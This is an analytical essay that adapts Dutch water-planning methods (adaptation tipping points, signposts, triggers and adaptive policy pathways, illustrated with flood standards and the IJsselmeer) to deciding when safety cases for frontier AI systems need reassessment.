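# Adaptation tipping points and adaptive policy pathways as a model for reassessing AI safety arguments

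## Plans and safety arguments that can expire

Dutch water researchers developed a planning method for decisions that must hold for decades, based on adaptation tipping points and adaptive policy pathways. An adaptation tipping point is the condition at which a measure or plan, such as a dike of a given height, no longer meets its objective. A pathway is a sequence of measures, each of which takes over before the previous one stops meeting the objective. Planners use the method for flood protection and freshwater supply, where nobody knows how fast the sea will rise. Developers of advanced AI systems face a similar difficulty with safety cases, which are structured arguments, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use and setting. It is an open question how much of the Dutch method would help keep these arguments up to date.

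A dike and a safety case can go out of date in much the same way. Engineers design a dike for the water levels they expect over its life, but after fifty years the sea may have risen beyond what they allowed for, even if the dike itself hasn't changed. Similarly, a developer may release a model because tests found that it could not help anyone carry out a serious attack. A year later, people may have found better ways to use the same model. Both approvals may have been sound when they were made, so rechecking the old calculations would not reveal the problem. Somebody would have to compare the old assumptions with current conditions.

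### Flood standards and an uncertain sea

About 60% of the Netherlands could flood from the sea, the lakes or the big rivers. After a storm surge killed 1,836 people in 1953, a government commission proposed safety standards in the form of yearly probabilities, according to the Expertise Network for Flood Protection's *Fundamentals of Flood Protection* (2016). Dikes along the Rhine and Meuse later had to withstand a river level that had a 1 in 1,250 chance of being exceeded in any one year. Over fifty years, the chance of the river exceeding that level at least once is 1 − (1 − 1/1,250)^50, or about 4%. This calculation assumes that the odds stay the same from year to year, but rising seas and changing rivers alter them.

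Since 2017 the standards have covered the probability of an actual flood, so that the strength of a dike counts as well as the water level. They rest partly on a basic level of protection: nobody behind a dike should run a yearly risk of dying in a flood above 1 in 100,000. To turn this into a requirement for a stretch of dike, planners calculate

P(flood) = 10⁻⁵ / (mortality × (1 − evacuation fraction))

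Mortality here is the share of people in the flooded area who would die if they stayed, and the evacuation fraction is the share who get out beforehand. In a large, deep polder (low land that stays dry only because of dikes and pumps), mortality is about 1 in 100. With no evacuation, the yearly flood probability may then be at most 1 in 1,000. If nine in ten people get out, it may be as high as 1 in 100. The required strength of a dike therefore depends on warning times and road capacity, which are not properties of the dike itself. If the roads became so busy that nobody could leave, people behind the same dike would face ten times the risk.

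Planners also have to estimate how much water to expect. Measurements go back perhaps a hundred years, so estimating a water level with a yearly chance of 1 in 10,000 requires a long extrapolation, even without climate change. *Zeespiegelstijging en Nederland* (2026), the final report of the Dutch research programme Kennisprogramma Zeespiegelstijging, puts sea-level rise by 2100 at about half a metre if the world cuts its emissions sharply and about 1 metre if it does nothing. In the extreme case, in which the Antarctic ice sheet becomes unstable, the rise is 2 metres. The Delta Programme, the national programme for flood protection and fresh water, estimates that the Rhine's flow could reach 17,000 to 22,000 cubic metres a second or more in 2100, while its safe capacity is 15,000 to 16,000. How much of that water would reach the Netherlands depends partly on German dikes. A breach there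 reduces the flow downstream, so stronger German dikes would send more water to the Netherlands.

Limited money and space make it hard to build for the worst case everywhere. Kennisprogramma Zeespiegelstijging projects that yearly spending on dikes will reach one and a half to two times its present level in the long run, and spending on sand for the coast three to seven times, depending on how fast the sea rises. If the sea rises 3 metres, which could happen within 150 years, more than 2,000 kilometres of defences would have to be several metres higher and up to tens of metres wider. The programme's researchers think protection is feasible up to 3 metres in any case, and in principle up to 5 if the rise is not too fast. The Delta Programme already expects costs of about €38 billion for 2015 to 2050, give or take 4 billion, against a budget of about €29 billion, mainly because more dikes need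 upgrading than planners had thought. A dike built for the mild scenario may be too low by 2080, while one built for the extreme scenario may tie up land and money needlessly for a century.

### What a safety case contains

Engineers have written safety cases for decades. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) dates their first formal use to the British nuclear industry in 1965. For frontier AI, meaning the most capable general-purpose systems, Buhl, Sett and colleagues (2024), in *Safety cases for frontier AI*, divide a safety case into four parts. The objective states what must be true for the system to count as safe enough. The argument, usually a hierarchy of claims, leads to that objective. The evidence, such as test results and expert judgement, supports the claims. The scope sets out the conditions under which the case holds: which system it covers, who can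 use the system and how, which safeguards are in place, and what is assumed.

They fill in these parts for an imaginary model that anyone with a free account can use. The objective is to keep the chance that the system causes an event with 1,000 or more deaths below 1 in 10 million a year. The argument is that the model is not capable enough to cause serious harm even if it tries. The evidence consists of capability tests, a forecast of later improvements and reports from red-teamers, people who attack a system to find its weaknesses.

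Buhl and colleagues offer this only as a sketch, and there is some reason to doubt the number in it. The Expertise Network for Flood Protection had a century of water levels to work from when it put the yearly chance of Dutch floods with at least 1,000 casualties at 1 in 5,000. The AI objective is 2,000 times stricter, and no comparable record exists for calculating whether a model meets it.

A safety case's external premises are its assumptions about the world outside the system, such as what tools attackers have. Suppose a developer argues that a chatbot cannot guide an untrained person through breaking into a company's network, because untrained volunteers tried it in March and failed. The argument also assumes that people outside the trial have no better tools to combine with the chatbot than the volunteers had, which the trial cannot show. If somebody publishes a free program in September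 that lets the model run commands, read the error messages and try again, the March results are still true but no longer support the conclusion. The share of people who can evacuate is a similar external premise in the safety argument for a dike.

A more basic problem is that nobody yet knows how to write a full and correct safety case for a frontier system, as Buhl, Hilton and colleagues concede in *How can safety cases be used to help with frontier AI safety?*, an article for the UK AI Security Institute. An expiry condition cannot fix an argument that was flawed from the start, because it only guards against a good argument later ceasing to hold.

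### Review by date and review by condition

The simplest way to decide when to reopen an approved plan or argument is to set a date. Dutch water authorities must assess every twelve years whether their primary flood defences, which hold back the sea, the large rivers and the large lakes, still meet the standards. One authority in North Holland assesses its regional defences every six years, according to HHNK's *Assessing safety*. A date is easy to enforce, and a thorough inspection can reveal problems nobody anticipated, but a fixed schedule doesn't take into account how fast conditions change.

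A conditional review starts when a specific event happens, regardless of the date. Dutch engineers design a dike reinforcement to last 50 to 100 years, based on the sea level and river flow they expect over that period. If either rises faster than expected, they have to strengthen the dike sooner, according to Kennisprogramma Zeespiegelstijging. The 50 to 100 years is only a forecast of when the water will reach the level at which the dike needs strengthening.

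Readers can easily mistake a condition for a date when the condition is expressed in units of time. The sketch by Buhl and colleagues includes a buffer for one year of expected gains from prompting and scaffolding (the software around a model that gives it tools and lets it work in steps). It adds a buffer for additional training and requires a new safety case once the buffers have run out. The one-year buffer is an amount of improvement that forecasters express in years, not a schedule for yearly review. If users find in four months the gains that forecasters expected in twelve, that part of the case lapses after four months.

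Conditions work only if somebody checks them. The Dutch system formally checks dikes during the periodic assessment, so a dike that falls short in year three might not be discovered until year twelve. That delay is probably tolerable when the sea rises over decades, but it would be far too long for a jailbreak, a trick that gets a model to ignore its safeguards. Buhl and colleagues at the AI Security Institute describe how a response team might return to the safety case as soon as a jailbreak appears on social media, and use the case to decide whether the existing safeguards suffice. Conditions also cover only the changes that somebody thought to name, which is a good reason to keep the date as well.

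Feakins and colleagues object that AI researchers have mostly treated the safety case as a justification for release, written once development is over. In safety engineering, a safety case covers the whole life of a system, from early design to decommissioning. The objection seems fair, although AI researchers do mention monitoring after release. But a general duty to keep a case current does not specify which changes should lead developers to reopen it. The capability thresholds that AI developers have published since 2023 are a partial answer.

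### The planners' vocabulary

Climate studies usually start from a scenario and work out its effects. Kwadijk, Haasnoot and colleagues (2010), in *Using adaptation tipping points to prepare for climate change*, started instead from the objectives of Dutch water management and asked how long the current strategy could keep meeting them. They called the amount of change at which it no longer can an adaptation tipping point, an idea with roots in earlier work on monitoring a plan's assumptions. Haasnoot, Kwakkel and colleagues (2013), in *Dynamic adaptive policy pathways*, call the time at which a measure reaches its tipping point its sell-by date, which depends on the scenario even though the tipping point does not.

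A child's car seat shows the difference between a tipping point and a sell-by date. If the maker rates the seat for children up to 18 kilograms, the tipping point is 18 kilograms, and nothing about the seat changes as the child approaches that weight. The sell-by date depends on how fast the child gains weight. A child who now weighs 14 kilograms will reach the limit in two years if she gains 2 kilograms a year, or in sixteen months if she gains 3.

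The child's weight is the parents' signpost, an indicator they monitor because it bears on whether the seat still works. Their lead time is the time they need to decide on, prepare and complete the next measure. Here, that means choosing, ordering and fitting the next seat, which may take three months. At 3 kilograms a year, the child gains 0.75 kilograms in that time, so the parents have to start by 17.25 kilograms. Cautious parents might choose 17 kilograms as their trigger, the signpost value at which a prepared response or a reassessment starts.

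The dates lie much further apart for sea level rise. A measure that can cope with at most 1 metre of rise would reach its tipping point around 2100 in the high scenario of Kennisprogramma Zeespiegelstijging and around 2200 in the low one. A plan is therefore in a better position if it depends on the amount of rise rather than the exact year, because planners can measure the rise as it happens and need the date only to judge how early to prepare. Haasnoot and colleagues ask that the date be "roughly right", and give the example of a tipping point 50 years away on average, 40 at the earliest and 60 at the latest.

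Planners speak of deep uncertainty when experts cannot agree on the model, the probabilities or the value of the outcomes. A child's future weight is uncertain in a milder way, because growth charts show how common each weight is at each age. The world's emissions over the coming decades are deeply uncertain, and what people will manage to do with a given AI model two years after its release very likely is too.

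Dutch law already contains a working trigger. Lanz, in *Implementing new safety norms in the Netherlands*, explains that each stretch of primary dike has a limit value, the highest flood probability the law allows, and a stricter signal value, at which reinforcement work should start. When the dike reaches the signal value, the responsible authority can apply for a subsidy of 90% of the cost. In the planners' terms, the limit value marks the tipping point and the signal value is the trigger. The gap between them has to cover the lead time, and the Expertise Network for Flood Protection confirms that it was intended to leave enough time to reinforce a dike after it passes the signal value and before it reaches the limit.

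An adaptation tipping point is a plan's failure to meet its objective, and it need not be dramatic. Because most people associate "tipping point" with an abrupt change in nature, such as the collapse of an ice sheet, MEDIATION's *Adaptation Turning Points*, a briefing note from a European research project, uses "turning point" instead. According to the Delta Programme, most primary flood defences in the Netherlands do not yet comply with the standards that took effect on 1 January 2017, and the target for compliance is 2050. Their flood probability is higher than the standards permit, but this does not mean a flood is imminent. The government changed the objective when the standards took effect, and the dikes were no weaker than before.

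An engineer who rates a dike for 1 metre of sea-level rise expects that under some condition it will no longer be good enough. She states that condition while there is still time to prepare something else, but she does not design the dike to fail once the rise exceeds 1 metre. A safety case, like a dike, has such a condition whether or not anybody writes it down.

Stating the condition early also makes it harder to change the objective unnoticed. MEDIATION's *Technical Policy Briefing Notes* say that planners often overlook the option of accepting the change and adjusting the objective. This is sometimes sensible. As seawater makes Dutch coastal farmland saltier, for example, growing different crops may be wiser than using scarce river water to keep salt out of every field. But adjusting the objective is also the most convenient option for a developer whose safety case has lapsed while the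 product is selling well. If the developer published the condition before release, outsiders can at least see that the model went past it and that the objective changed afterwards.

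## 1993 to 2010: from monitored assumptions to adaptation tipping points

The idea of monitoring a plan's assumptions came from military planning. The US Army used to plan up to thirty years ahead by extending current trends. Trends are a poor guide when the future is very uncertain, as it was after the Soviet empire collapsed in the late 1980s. Researchers at RAND, an American policy research institute, developed an alternative in a series of projects for the Army. *Assumption-Based Planning* (Dewar, Builder and colleagues, 1993) presents it mainly as a way to improve an existing plan. The planner looks for the assumptions on which the plan depends and asks which could fail, rather than trying to predict the future.

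### Finding the assumptions in a plan

Dewar and colleagues define an assumption as any assertion about the future that underlies a plan, however certain it seems. They call an assumption important only if the plan would have to change significantly if it were false. For example, the Army assumed that it would fight alongside the forces of other nations, and had spent a great deal on preparing for this. But its plan would have stayed the same if it had to fight alone, so the assumption was not important. The Army also assumed that its long-range weapons would be effective. This assumption was important, because the plan would have needed significant changes if they were not.

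The plan did not state its assumption about long-range weapons. The RAND team inferred it from how heavily the plan relied on the weapons and from the lack of any discussion of what to do if they failed. After reading the documents and interviewing their writers, the team listed 23 assumptions, 15 explicit and 8 implicit. In the published sample of nine, only the implicit ones were arguably important. This is only one plan, but the result makes sense because people are more likely to have prepared for the things they thought to write down. A safety case is supposed to list its assumptions, and the ones missing from the list may matter most.

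An assumption is vulnerable if a plausible event could make it fail within the planning horizon, the furthest point ahead that the plan considers. Without a horizon, every assumption is vulnerable. The Army had long assumed that it would keep large forces in Europe, and the RAND team listed five ways in which this could have stopped being true:

- The threat could have disappeared.
- An enemy could have overrun Europe.
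- The Europeans could have asked the Army to leave.
- American public opinion could have forced a withdrawal.
- The United States could have disbanded its army.

The threat did disappear, although the team concedes that nobody would have picked this as the most plausible of the five. They therefore advise planners to collect things that could happen, without narrowing the list to a best guess.

To get experts to think beyond current trends, the team asked them to imagine that they had been asleep for thirty years. They could ask ten yes-or-no questions about the new world before guessing the Army's missions in it. Sixteen people began the exercise and fourteen finished all three rounds. The questions were more useful to the team than any answers would have been, because they showed what the experts thought possible. Somebody who asks whether the United Nations now has enough military power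 to enforce sanctions evidently thinks that it might. The team then compared the questions with its list of assumptions. A United Nations with that much power, for example, would threaten the assumption that the Army would keep a primary role in maintaining global stability. The team admits that it had no systematic procedure for this matching. All the participants worked at RAND, so they probably shared some blind spots.

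### What makes a good signpost

The planner then chooses signposts for each vulnerable assumption. Dewar's later book, also titled *Assumption-Based Planning*, gives the example of an outdoor dinner planned for a warm evening. That morning's forecast of rain is a signpost, and it comes early enough to move the dinner indoors or postpone it.

The RAND report defines a signpost as an event or threshold that clearly indicates a change in an assumption's vulnerability. Later planners split this into an indicator and the value at which they act on it. Clear indications are also hard to find. If the United Nations stepped into one conflict in place of the United States, this would hardly prove that it had taken over as the world's policeman, and Dewar and colleagues think that even seven conflicts in a row would leave some doubt. Planners have to judge how many instances, for and against, are enough.

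Weapons technology is easier to monitor. An enemy usually demonstrates a new weapon before putting it into service, and planners know roughly how long the delay between the two is, so they can estimate when the weapon will be in service. Even so, anti-tank weapons came as a surprise in the Arab-Israeli War of 1973. An opponent may also send false signals, so the RAND team recommends signposts that are hard to fake.

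A good signpost can look remote from the assumption it bears on. When Shell was considering a very expensive platform for the Troll gas field, its calculations assumed that the price of gas would hold. European countries had informally agreed to leave no more than 35% of their oil and gas markets open to the Soviet Union. If relations improved and the agreement lapsed, cheap Soviet gas could bring the price down. Shell's planners identified people who might lead a reform of the Soviet economy, including Mikhail Gorbachev and the economist Abel Aganbegyan. When Gorbachev made Aganbegyan his chief economic adviser in 1985, the appointment was a signpost for Shell about the price of gas. The strategist Peter Schwartz, who tells this story in a book, gives no details of how Shell responded, so it is better evidence that people can choose such signposts than that the signposts improve decisions.

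Dewar and colleagues acknowledge that nobody can prove in the short term that a planning method works, and that following one plan for decades wouldn't prove it either unless a competing plan ran in parallel. They propose judging a method by whether planners find it useful, and report that Army planners found theirs useful. This is a weak test, because people can find a method useful without making better decisions.

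### Adaptive policymaking and its four responses

Walker and colleagues (2001) and Kwakkel and colleagues (2010) built on this work in a method called adaptive policymaking. As Haasnoot and colleagues describe it, planners first set objectives and write a basic plan. They then look for ways the plan could fail or do better than expected. They deal with some of these immediately and prepare responses to the others, which they use only if a trigger occurs.

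Suppose a town takes its drinking water from a river near the sea. When the river runs low, salt water pushes upstream and the town has to close its inlet. Its basic plan is to fill a reservoir while the river is fresh and draw on it while the river is salty. The engineers expect the inlet to close for up to 30 days a year, and they build a reservoir that holds 40 days' supply.

The town can take four kinds of action immediately. Mitigating actions reduce likely harms. The reservoir will take up farmland, so the town compensates the farmers. Hedging actions spread or reduce uncertain harms, as a pipe to the next town's supply would. Seizing actions use opportunities that are likely to arise, such as renting out the reservoir's surface for solar panels. Shaping actions make the plan more likely to succeed. The town might pay upstream growers to take less water in dry summers so that the river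 stays fresh for longer.

The town's signpost is the number of days a year on which the inlet is closed. It can attach several triggers to this one number, each with a different response:

- A defensive response protects the basic plan without changing it. After 30 closed days in a year, the town bans the watering of gardens.
- A corrective response adjusts the plan. If closures reach 35 days, the town enlarges the reservoir.
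- A capitalizing response takes advantage of good news. If closures stay below 10 days for several years, the town sells spare water to its neighbours.
- A reassessment reopens the whole plan. Planners start one when the analysis and assumptions critical to the plan's success have clearly lost their validity.

It is easiest to see when only a reassessment will do by working out where correction stops helping. Say the town's permit allows it to pump at most 1.25 days' supply on each day the inlet is open. If the inlet is closed for n days, the town can collect enough water for the year only if

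1.25 × (365 − n) ≥ 365

which means that n can be at most 73. At 50 closed days, a larger reservoir solves the problem. At 80 closed days, no reservoir is large enough, because the town can't collect a year's water in the time that remains. The plan assumed that the river would be fresh for long enough to fill the reservoir, and this is no longer true. The town needs another source of water, and since that may take ten years to arrange, it has to start reassessing well before closures reach 73 days.

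Corrections can delay a reassessment that is already due. Each enlargement of the reservoir looks sensible by itself and is easier to approve than a new source of water. A developer who patches one jailbreak after another could be delaying a reassessment in the same way. If the safety case argued that the model was not capable of serious harm, and users have shown that it is, a patch does not restore that argument, even if it stops the latest attack.

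The town could calculate its limit in one line of arithmetic because its plan was so simple. Planners for a real river delta can learn from adaptive policymaking that they need triggers, but it gives them much less help in calculating the point at which their plan fails. Dutch researchers took up this problem for a practical reason.

### Starting from the objective

By the late 2000s, Dutch water managers had trouble keeping up with new climate scenarios, according to *A history of futures* (Haasnoot and Middelkoop, 2012), a review of six decades of scenario use in the Netherlands. In 2003 the authorities agreed that regional water managers should design their measures for at least a central estimate of the climate in 2050. Three years later KNMI, the national weather institute, published four new scenarios and deliberately left out a central one. The authorities revised their agreement in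 2008 and prescribed one of the four for each kind of problem. In 2009 KNMI judged the two scenarios with moderate warming to be less plausible than the others, which made part of the guidance out of date again. The government's national water plan warned that a constant supply of new scenarios could lead people to postpone decisions.

Part of the trouble was that planners designed measures for the effects of a particular scenario, so they had to start again whenever the scenario changed. Kwadijk and colleagues started from the objective instead, so they needed scenarios only at the end, to estimate when the present strategy would fail. Haasnoot and Middelkoop point out that with this approach, planners have to update only the timing when new scenarios appear. Some of this thinking had already appeared in *De klimaatbestendigheid van Nederland Waterland* (Jeuken, Kwadijk and van Waveren,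 2008), a report for the Dutch water ministry. It listed the *knikpunten*, or points at which a line bends, in the management of the country's main waters.

The IJsselmeer, a large Dutch lake, shows how the reversed order works. The IJssel, a branch of the Rhine, flows into the lake, which drains through a dam into the Wadden Sea at low tide. The objective is to remove surplus water, and the present strategy is to drain it by gravity. If the sea rises by 0.65 metres, the lake will be lower than the sea even at low tide and gravity drainage will become virtually impossible, according to the Delta Programme's *What is the situation regarding the rising sea level*. The 0.65-metre threshold follows from the levels of the lake and the tides, so calculating it doesn't require a climate scenario.

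The date when gravity can no longer drain the lake depends on the sea-level scenario. If the sea rises about half a metre by 2100, gravity will still drain the lake at the end of the century, but if it rises about 1 metre, drainage will fail before then. Pumping would be the next measure. According to the Delta Programme, with a rise of 1.75 metres the dam would need pumps that can move between 1,000 and 3,200 cubic metres of water a second, depending on flood safety requirements.

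In some places, whether a tipping point arrives at all depends on the emissions scenario. *The economically optimal mix and timing of coastal adaptation in Europe*, a study that covers the period to 2150, includes flood plains where people can adjust to higher water for a while without building defences or moving away. On the Mediterranean and Black Sea coasts, these adjustments stop being enough around the start of the next century if emissions are low, and in the middle or at the end of this century if they are very high. The stretch of European coast that reaches no such tipping point by 2150 is five times as long in the low scenario as in the high one. So a planner who knows the threshold still has to decide how much to spend on preparing for a tipping point that may never arrive.

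### Fresh water before floods

Kwadijk and colleagues applied their approach to flood defence, drinking water supply and the protection of Rotterdam's harbour, to show decision makers which problems would come first, and when. They found that climate change and sea-level rise were more likely to threaten the fresh water supply in the west of the Netherlands than to cause flooding.

The reason is that salt water moves up the rivers when their flow is low, and water managers then have to close the inlets that supply farms and towns. The water at the Gouda inlet was already too salty to use about once every ten years, and planners later estimated that the inlet would probably become unreliable around 2050 if the climate changed quickly. Engineers can strengthen a dike when the sea rises, but raising an inlet doesn't make the river water there fresh. The storm surge barrier near Rotterdam will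 also have to close more often as the sea rises, and ships can't pass while it is closed. A measure can therefore keep meeting its flood objective while it gets worse at keeping the port open.

Later research has supported the order in which these problems arise. *The Impact of Extreme Sea Level Rise on the National Strategies*, a modelling study of the Netherlands, likewise found that flood protection can cope with 3 metres of sea-level rise. Maintaining the fresh-water strategy will be harder, because flushing salt out of canals and low-lying land takes river water that other users also need. Dry periods and low river flows also do more to make Dutch water salty than sea-level rise does, so they are more informative signposts for the fresh-water strategy than sea level.

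Kwadijk and colleagues report that policymakers found it useful to have uncertainty expressed as the period in which the present strategy would remain effective. That seems plausible, since "this inlet will probably last until between 2040 and 2070" (the dates are illustrative) is easier to act on than four projections of rainfall. But this is the researchers' own account of how people received their work, and it doesn't show whether the decisions improved.

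A second Dutch team tested the country's flood policy in a similar way in 2012, using scenarios and flood simulations up to about 2050. They found that climate change would increase flood risk significantly, but that economic development would increase it more. Flood risk depends on both the chance of a flood and the damage it would do. If the chance of a flood rises by half and the value of the property behind the dike triples, the expected damage becomes four and a half times as large. The growth in property value, which the sea-level gauge would not measure, accounts for more of that increase than the higher chance of flooding does.

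The team also found that the Netherlands could continue its flood policy for centuries, provided the sea rose no faster than 1.5 metres per century. Unlike the threshold for the IJsselmeer, which is a height, this one is a rate, because engineers can keep adding to dikes and beaches if the sea rises slowly enough. The extreme scenario of 2 metres by 2100 would exceed that rate, while the scenario of 1 metre would not.

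The Dutch may have reason to replace the policy even if it would remain adequate for centuries. *Adaptive flood risk management planning based on a comprehensive flood risk conceptualisation* takes up the team's argument that other policies might perform better, cost less and bring more benefits than the present one, which relies almost entirely on embankments and adding sand to the coast. A tipping point shows when a plan stops being good enough, but a better plan may be available long before then. Planners who wait for the tipping point to consider alternatives could spend decades on an adequate but expensive policy.

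### Who decides what counts as failure

One objection to the approach is that many of its thresholds are social choices, although they look like facts about nature. In an example from MEDIATION, flood defences fail their safety standards once the sea is 0.2 metres above its 1990 level. With a stricter standard, they would fail earlier even if the sea rose at the same speed. The 0.65-metre threshold for the IJsselmeer would also change if the government decided to keep the lake at a higher level.

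Even limits that researchers describe as physical depend partly on money and technology. *Physical limits of sea-level rise adaptation in global river deltas* assesses whether deltas could build new land out into the sea, which requires sand from the seabed. The study assumes that sand can be mined in water up to 30 metres deep under current practice. It lowers this depth to 15 metres where resources are scarce and raises it to 60 metres where methods are more advanced, so two deltas with the same seabed could have different limits if one is richer.

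MEDIATION's researchers, who draw on work by Werners and colleagues, accept that the thresholds are choices and see this as a reason to discuss them openly. How much change and risk a society will accept is a normative question, and people have to answer it to carry out this kind of assessment. Alongside official standards, the researchers include informal thresholds, such as how much people are willing to invest or which parts of their cultural identity they want to protect. They also ask how thresholds differ between groups, since a farmer may find the water too salty long before a shipping company notices a problem.

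This answer is good but incomplete. Once a society has chosen a safety standard, engineers can work out the sea level at which a dike will no longer meet it, and they can be right or wrong about that, so the choice of standard doesn't make the rest of the calculation arbitrary. But engineers have no authority to choose the standard for everyone else, and they can't do the calculation without one.

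Dutch flood protection has numerical legal standards, but the goals for fresh water were much less precise. According to *Lessons learned from applying adaptation pathways in flood risk management*, planners tried to define when the next generation of fresh-water measures should begin, but had to put the attempt on hold because nobody had settled how much fresh water the country needed to guarantee. They had expected problems with fresh water to arise before problems with flood protection.

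## 2011 to 2016: joining measures into pathways

Planners who know the tipping point of their present strategy still have to decide which measure should follow it. They also need to know whether the measure they choose now will get in the way of one they may want later. For example, a town that allows houses on the low land beside its river can no longer widen the river there, and may have to keep raising its dikes instead.

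Researchers who studied such sequences of measures called them adaptation pathways. In 2013 Haasnoot and colleagues combined this work with adaptive policymaking, because each approach supplied something the other lacked. Adaptive policymaking gave planners signposts, triggers and prepared responses, but little help in putting measures in order or in choosing between acting now and waiting for a trigger. Adaptation pathways gave them the order and rough timing, but no guidance on turning these into a plan that somebody could carry out. The combined method, Dynamic Adaptive Policy Pathways, has ten steps:

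1. Describe the system and its main uncertainties, and define success as a set of measurable targets.
2. Compare the present situation and possible future ones with those targets, assuming no new policy, to find the gaps.
3. List measures that could close the gaps.
4. Estimate the effects and the sell-by date of each measure in each scenario, and drop the measures that don't help.
5. Join the remaining measures into pathways and draw them on a map.
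6. Choose a manageable number of preferred pathways, perhaps two to four, that reflect different views of what matters.
7. Prepare actions that will keep each pathway on course, with signposts and triggers for starting them.
8. Write the plan, which separates what to do now, what to do now to keep later options open, and what can wait.
9. Carry out the immediate actions.
10. Monitor the signposts, and start, change or stop actions in response.

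Planners may repeat steps 3 to 5 several times, because estimating a measure's effects can reveal new problems that call for further measures. *Designing Adaptive Policy Pathways for Sustainable Water Management under Uncertainty* (Haasnoot, Kwakkel and Walker, 2012) describes an earlier version of the method, in which planners return to step 2 when the whole plan needs reassessment. They then reconsider the choice of measures but keep the definition of success from step 1.

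### How to read a pathways map

The map in step 5 looks like a metro map. Haasnoot, Middelkoop and colleagues (2012) give a small example in *Exploring pathways for sustainable water management in river deltas*, using an invented river called the Waas, based on a branch of the Rhine. They counted a measure as having failed when the water was too low for ships more than 2% of the time, or about seven days a year, for four years in a row.

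They simulated 100 years of river flow 30 times, ten times for each of three climate scenarios. Each run went year by year, because a snapshot of the average climate in 2050 would not show four bad years in a row.

Time runs from left to right on the map, and each measure has its own horizontal line. The present policy, which is to keep using large ships, has a line that stops after only four years. The mark at its end is a terminal, which stands for a tipping point. Circles mark transfer stations, where planners can switch to another measure. Four lines are open to them after the first terminal:

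- Small ships meet the target for the full 100 years in every scenario.
- Large-scale dredging of the riverbed does so too.
- Medium-sized ships reach a terminal within a few years, and planners then have to transfer again.
- Small-scale dredging lasts 100 years in two scenarios, but only about 77 to 86 years in the most severe one. Its line therefore has a terminal late in the century and continues beyond it as a dashed line, for the scenarios in which it still works.

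A pathway is any continuous route from the left edge of the map to the right, and planners can't go back along it. Every route meets the minimum target, so planners compare routes on their costs and side effects, which they list on a scorecard beside the map.

The measure that lasts longest is not always the best one to start with. In the researchers' estimates, small-scale dredging costs far less than replacing the fleet, and planners can switch from it to any of the other three measures without extra cost. Starting with small-scale dredging would be risky only in the most severe scenario, and only after more than 75 years.

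A map can have several time axes, one for each scenario. The same terminal might line up with 2050 on the axis for rapid climate change and 2080 on the axis for slow change (the years are illustrative). Adding a climate scenario then requires only a new axis, provided that the scenarios differ in how fast conditions change and not in which measures work.

Planners also have to allow for lead time, which the researchers' first maps did not include. If a line ends in year 80 and a new fleet takes 15 years to order and build, planners have to choose the fleet by year 65. This deadline is called the decision node.

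### The IJsselmeer as a reservoir

In 2013 Haasnoot and colleagues tried the full method on a real place, the IJsselmeer, a lake that supplies large parts of the Netherlands with fresh water in dry periods. They defined success as 100 years without floods, water shortages no more than once in ten years, and no harm to nature. In their scenarios, the sea rose by 35 to 85 centimetres by 2100, and the population went from 16 million to either 12 or 24 million. Summer rainfall fell by 19% in the drier climate scenario.

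Planners can either store more water in the lake or reduce the demand for it. The researchers estimated how long each measure would be enough by itself:

| Measure | Sufficient until | Relative cost |
|---|---|---|
| Improve the present plan with flexible lake levels | 2030–2040 | none or minor |
| Send more Rhine water to the lake in droughts | 2040 | none or minor |
| Raise the lake to +0.1 m, with present infrastructure | 2050–2060 | none or minor |
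| Use water more efficiently in the regions | 2050–2070 | some |
| Let the lake fall to −0.6 m in dry periods | 2060–2070 | some |
| Raise the lake to +0.6 m in spring | 2070–2090 | some |
| Let the lake fall to −0.8 m in dry periods, with new infrastructure | 2100 | moderate |
| Raise the lake to +1.1 m in spring | after 2100 | moderate |
| Switch to crops that tolerate salt or drought | after 2100 | moderate |
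| Turn farmland into nature or towns | after 2100 | some |

The heights appear to be relative to NAP, the Dutch reference level, which is close to the average level of the North Sea. According to Rijkswaterstaat's *The IJsselmeer and Markermeer* (2025), the lake may now vary between 0.10 and 0.30 metres below NAP in summer. Raising it to +0.1 metres would add 0.2 to 0.4 metres to the present summer level.

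The researchers worked out the dates for storage by expressing the demand for water as a layer of the lake. They had estimates of how many centimetres the lake would have to supply in an average, a dry and an extremely dry year, in 2050 and in 2100, and assumed that conditions would change in a straight line. Suppose that a dry year takes 30 centimetres in 2050 and 80 in 2100. Demand then grows by 1 centimetre a year, and in year t it is

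30 + (t − 2050)

A lake that can supply 50 centimetres of water meets demand until 2070. The demand figures are invented, but they illustrate why a higher spring level remains sufficient for longer, because it gives water managers a thicker layer to draw on.

Haasnoot and colleagues conclude that the present plan will probably be enough for about 30 years and that small improvements will add about 10. These figures do not fit the table well. Thirty years from 2013 is 2043, but the table shows even the improved plan failing between 2030 and 2040. The dates are best read as a rough ranking of the measures.

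### Which measures rule out others

Some measures on the list exclude each other. To prevent floods, the government could let the lake rise with the sea and keep draining it by gravity, or it could hold the lake at its present level and install large pumps. Choosing the pumps would rule out all the measures that store fresh water by raising the lake, even if nobody intended that. The government's later compromise, the Delta Programme's *Delta Decision for the IJsselmeer Area*, provides for new pumps but also allows the average winter level to rise by up to 30 centimetres after 2050.

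The researchers ruled out other sequences as illogical but left them on the map in a fainter colour. It makes little sense to start with a big measure, such as raising the lake to +1.1 metres, because the country may never need it and can still do it later. It also makes little sense to change crops or move farms after paying for a much higher lake.

A measure can also cause problems elsewhere. If more Rhine water goes to the IJsselmeer, less goes to the branches that hold back salt water in the west, so the inlet at Gouda becomes less reliable. Part of the west might then need water from the lake. A map of the lake alone would make this measure look better than it is.

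Delaying large measures makes sense only if they remain available. In the Waas study, Haasnoot and colleagues suggest giving the river more room before raising the dikes, or at least reserving the land, since new buildings could otherwise take up the space. Dikes can usually be raised later, but it is hard to clear a floodplain once it is full of houses.

### A first step that suits everyone

People who agree on the target may still prefer different pathways to it. The researchers drew preferred pathways for three stereotypes. The hierarchist trusts the government to control the water and prefers to manage lake levels and water use. The egalitarian cares most about nature and fairness, and would change crops or move farms to suit the available water. The individualist relies on markets and technology, and would encourage efficient water use and drought-tolerant crops.

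These routes partly overlap, and the researchers suggest combining them. The regions would first use water more efficiently, for instance by keeping brackish groundwater in a separate area, which would reduce the fresh water needed to flush out salt. If that stopped being enough, the government would raise the lake to +0.1 metres. Only after that would it have to choose between a much higher lake and different crops. The researchers think all three groups could accept the first step, so the government could start without settling the argument about the last one. But they inferred this from stereotypes, and farmers who have to pay for the more efficient system might object.

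The plan lists a few things to do now so that later options stay open:

- Planning rules could require any new buildings outside the dikes to cope with a higher lake, because ordinary houses there would make it very hard to raise the level.
- When sluices and other structures need replacing, engineers could build the new ones for future water levels.
- The government could pay for research into crops that tolerate salt or drought.

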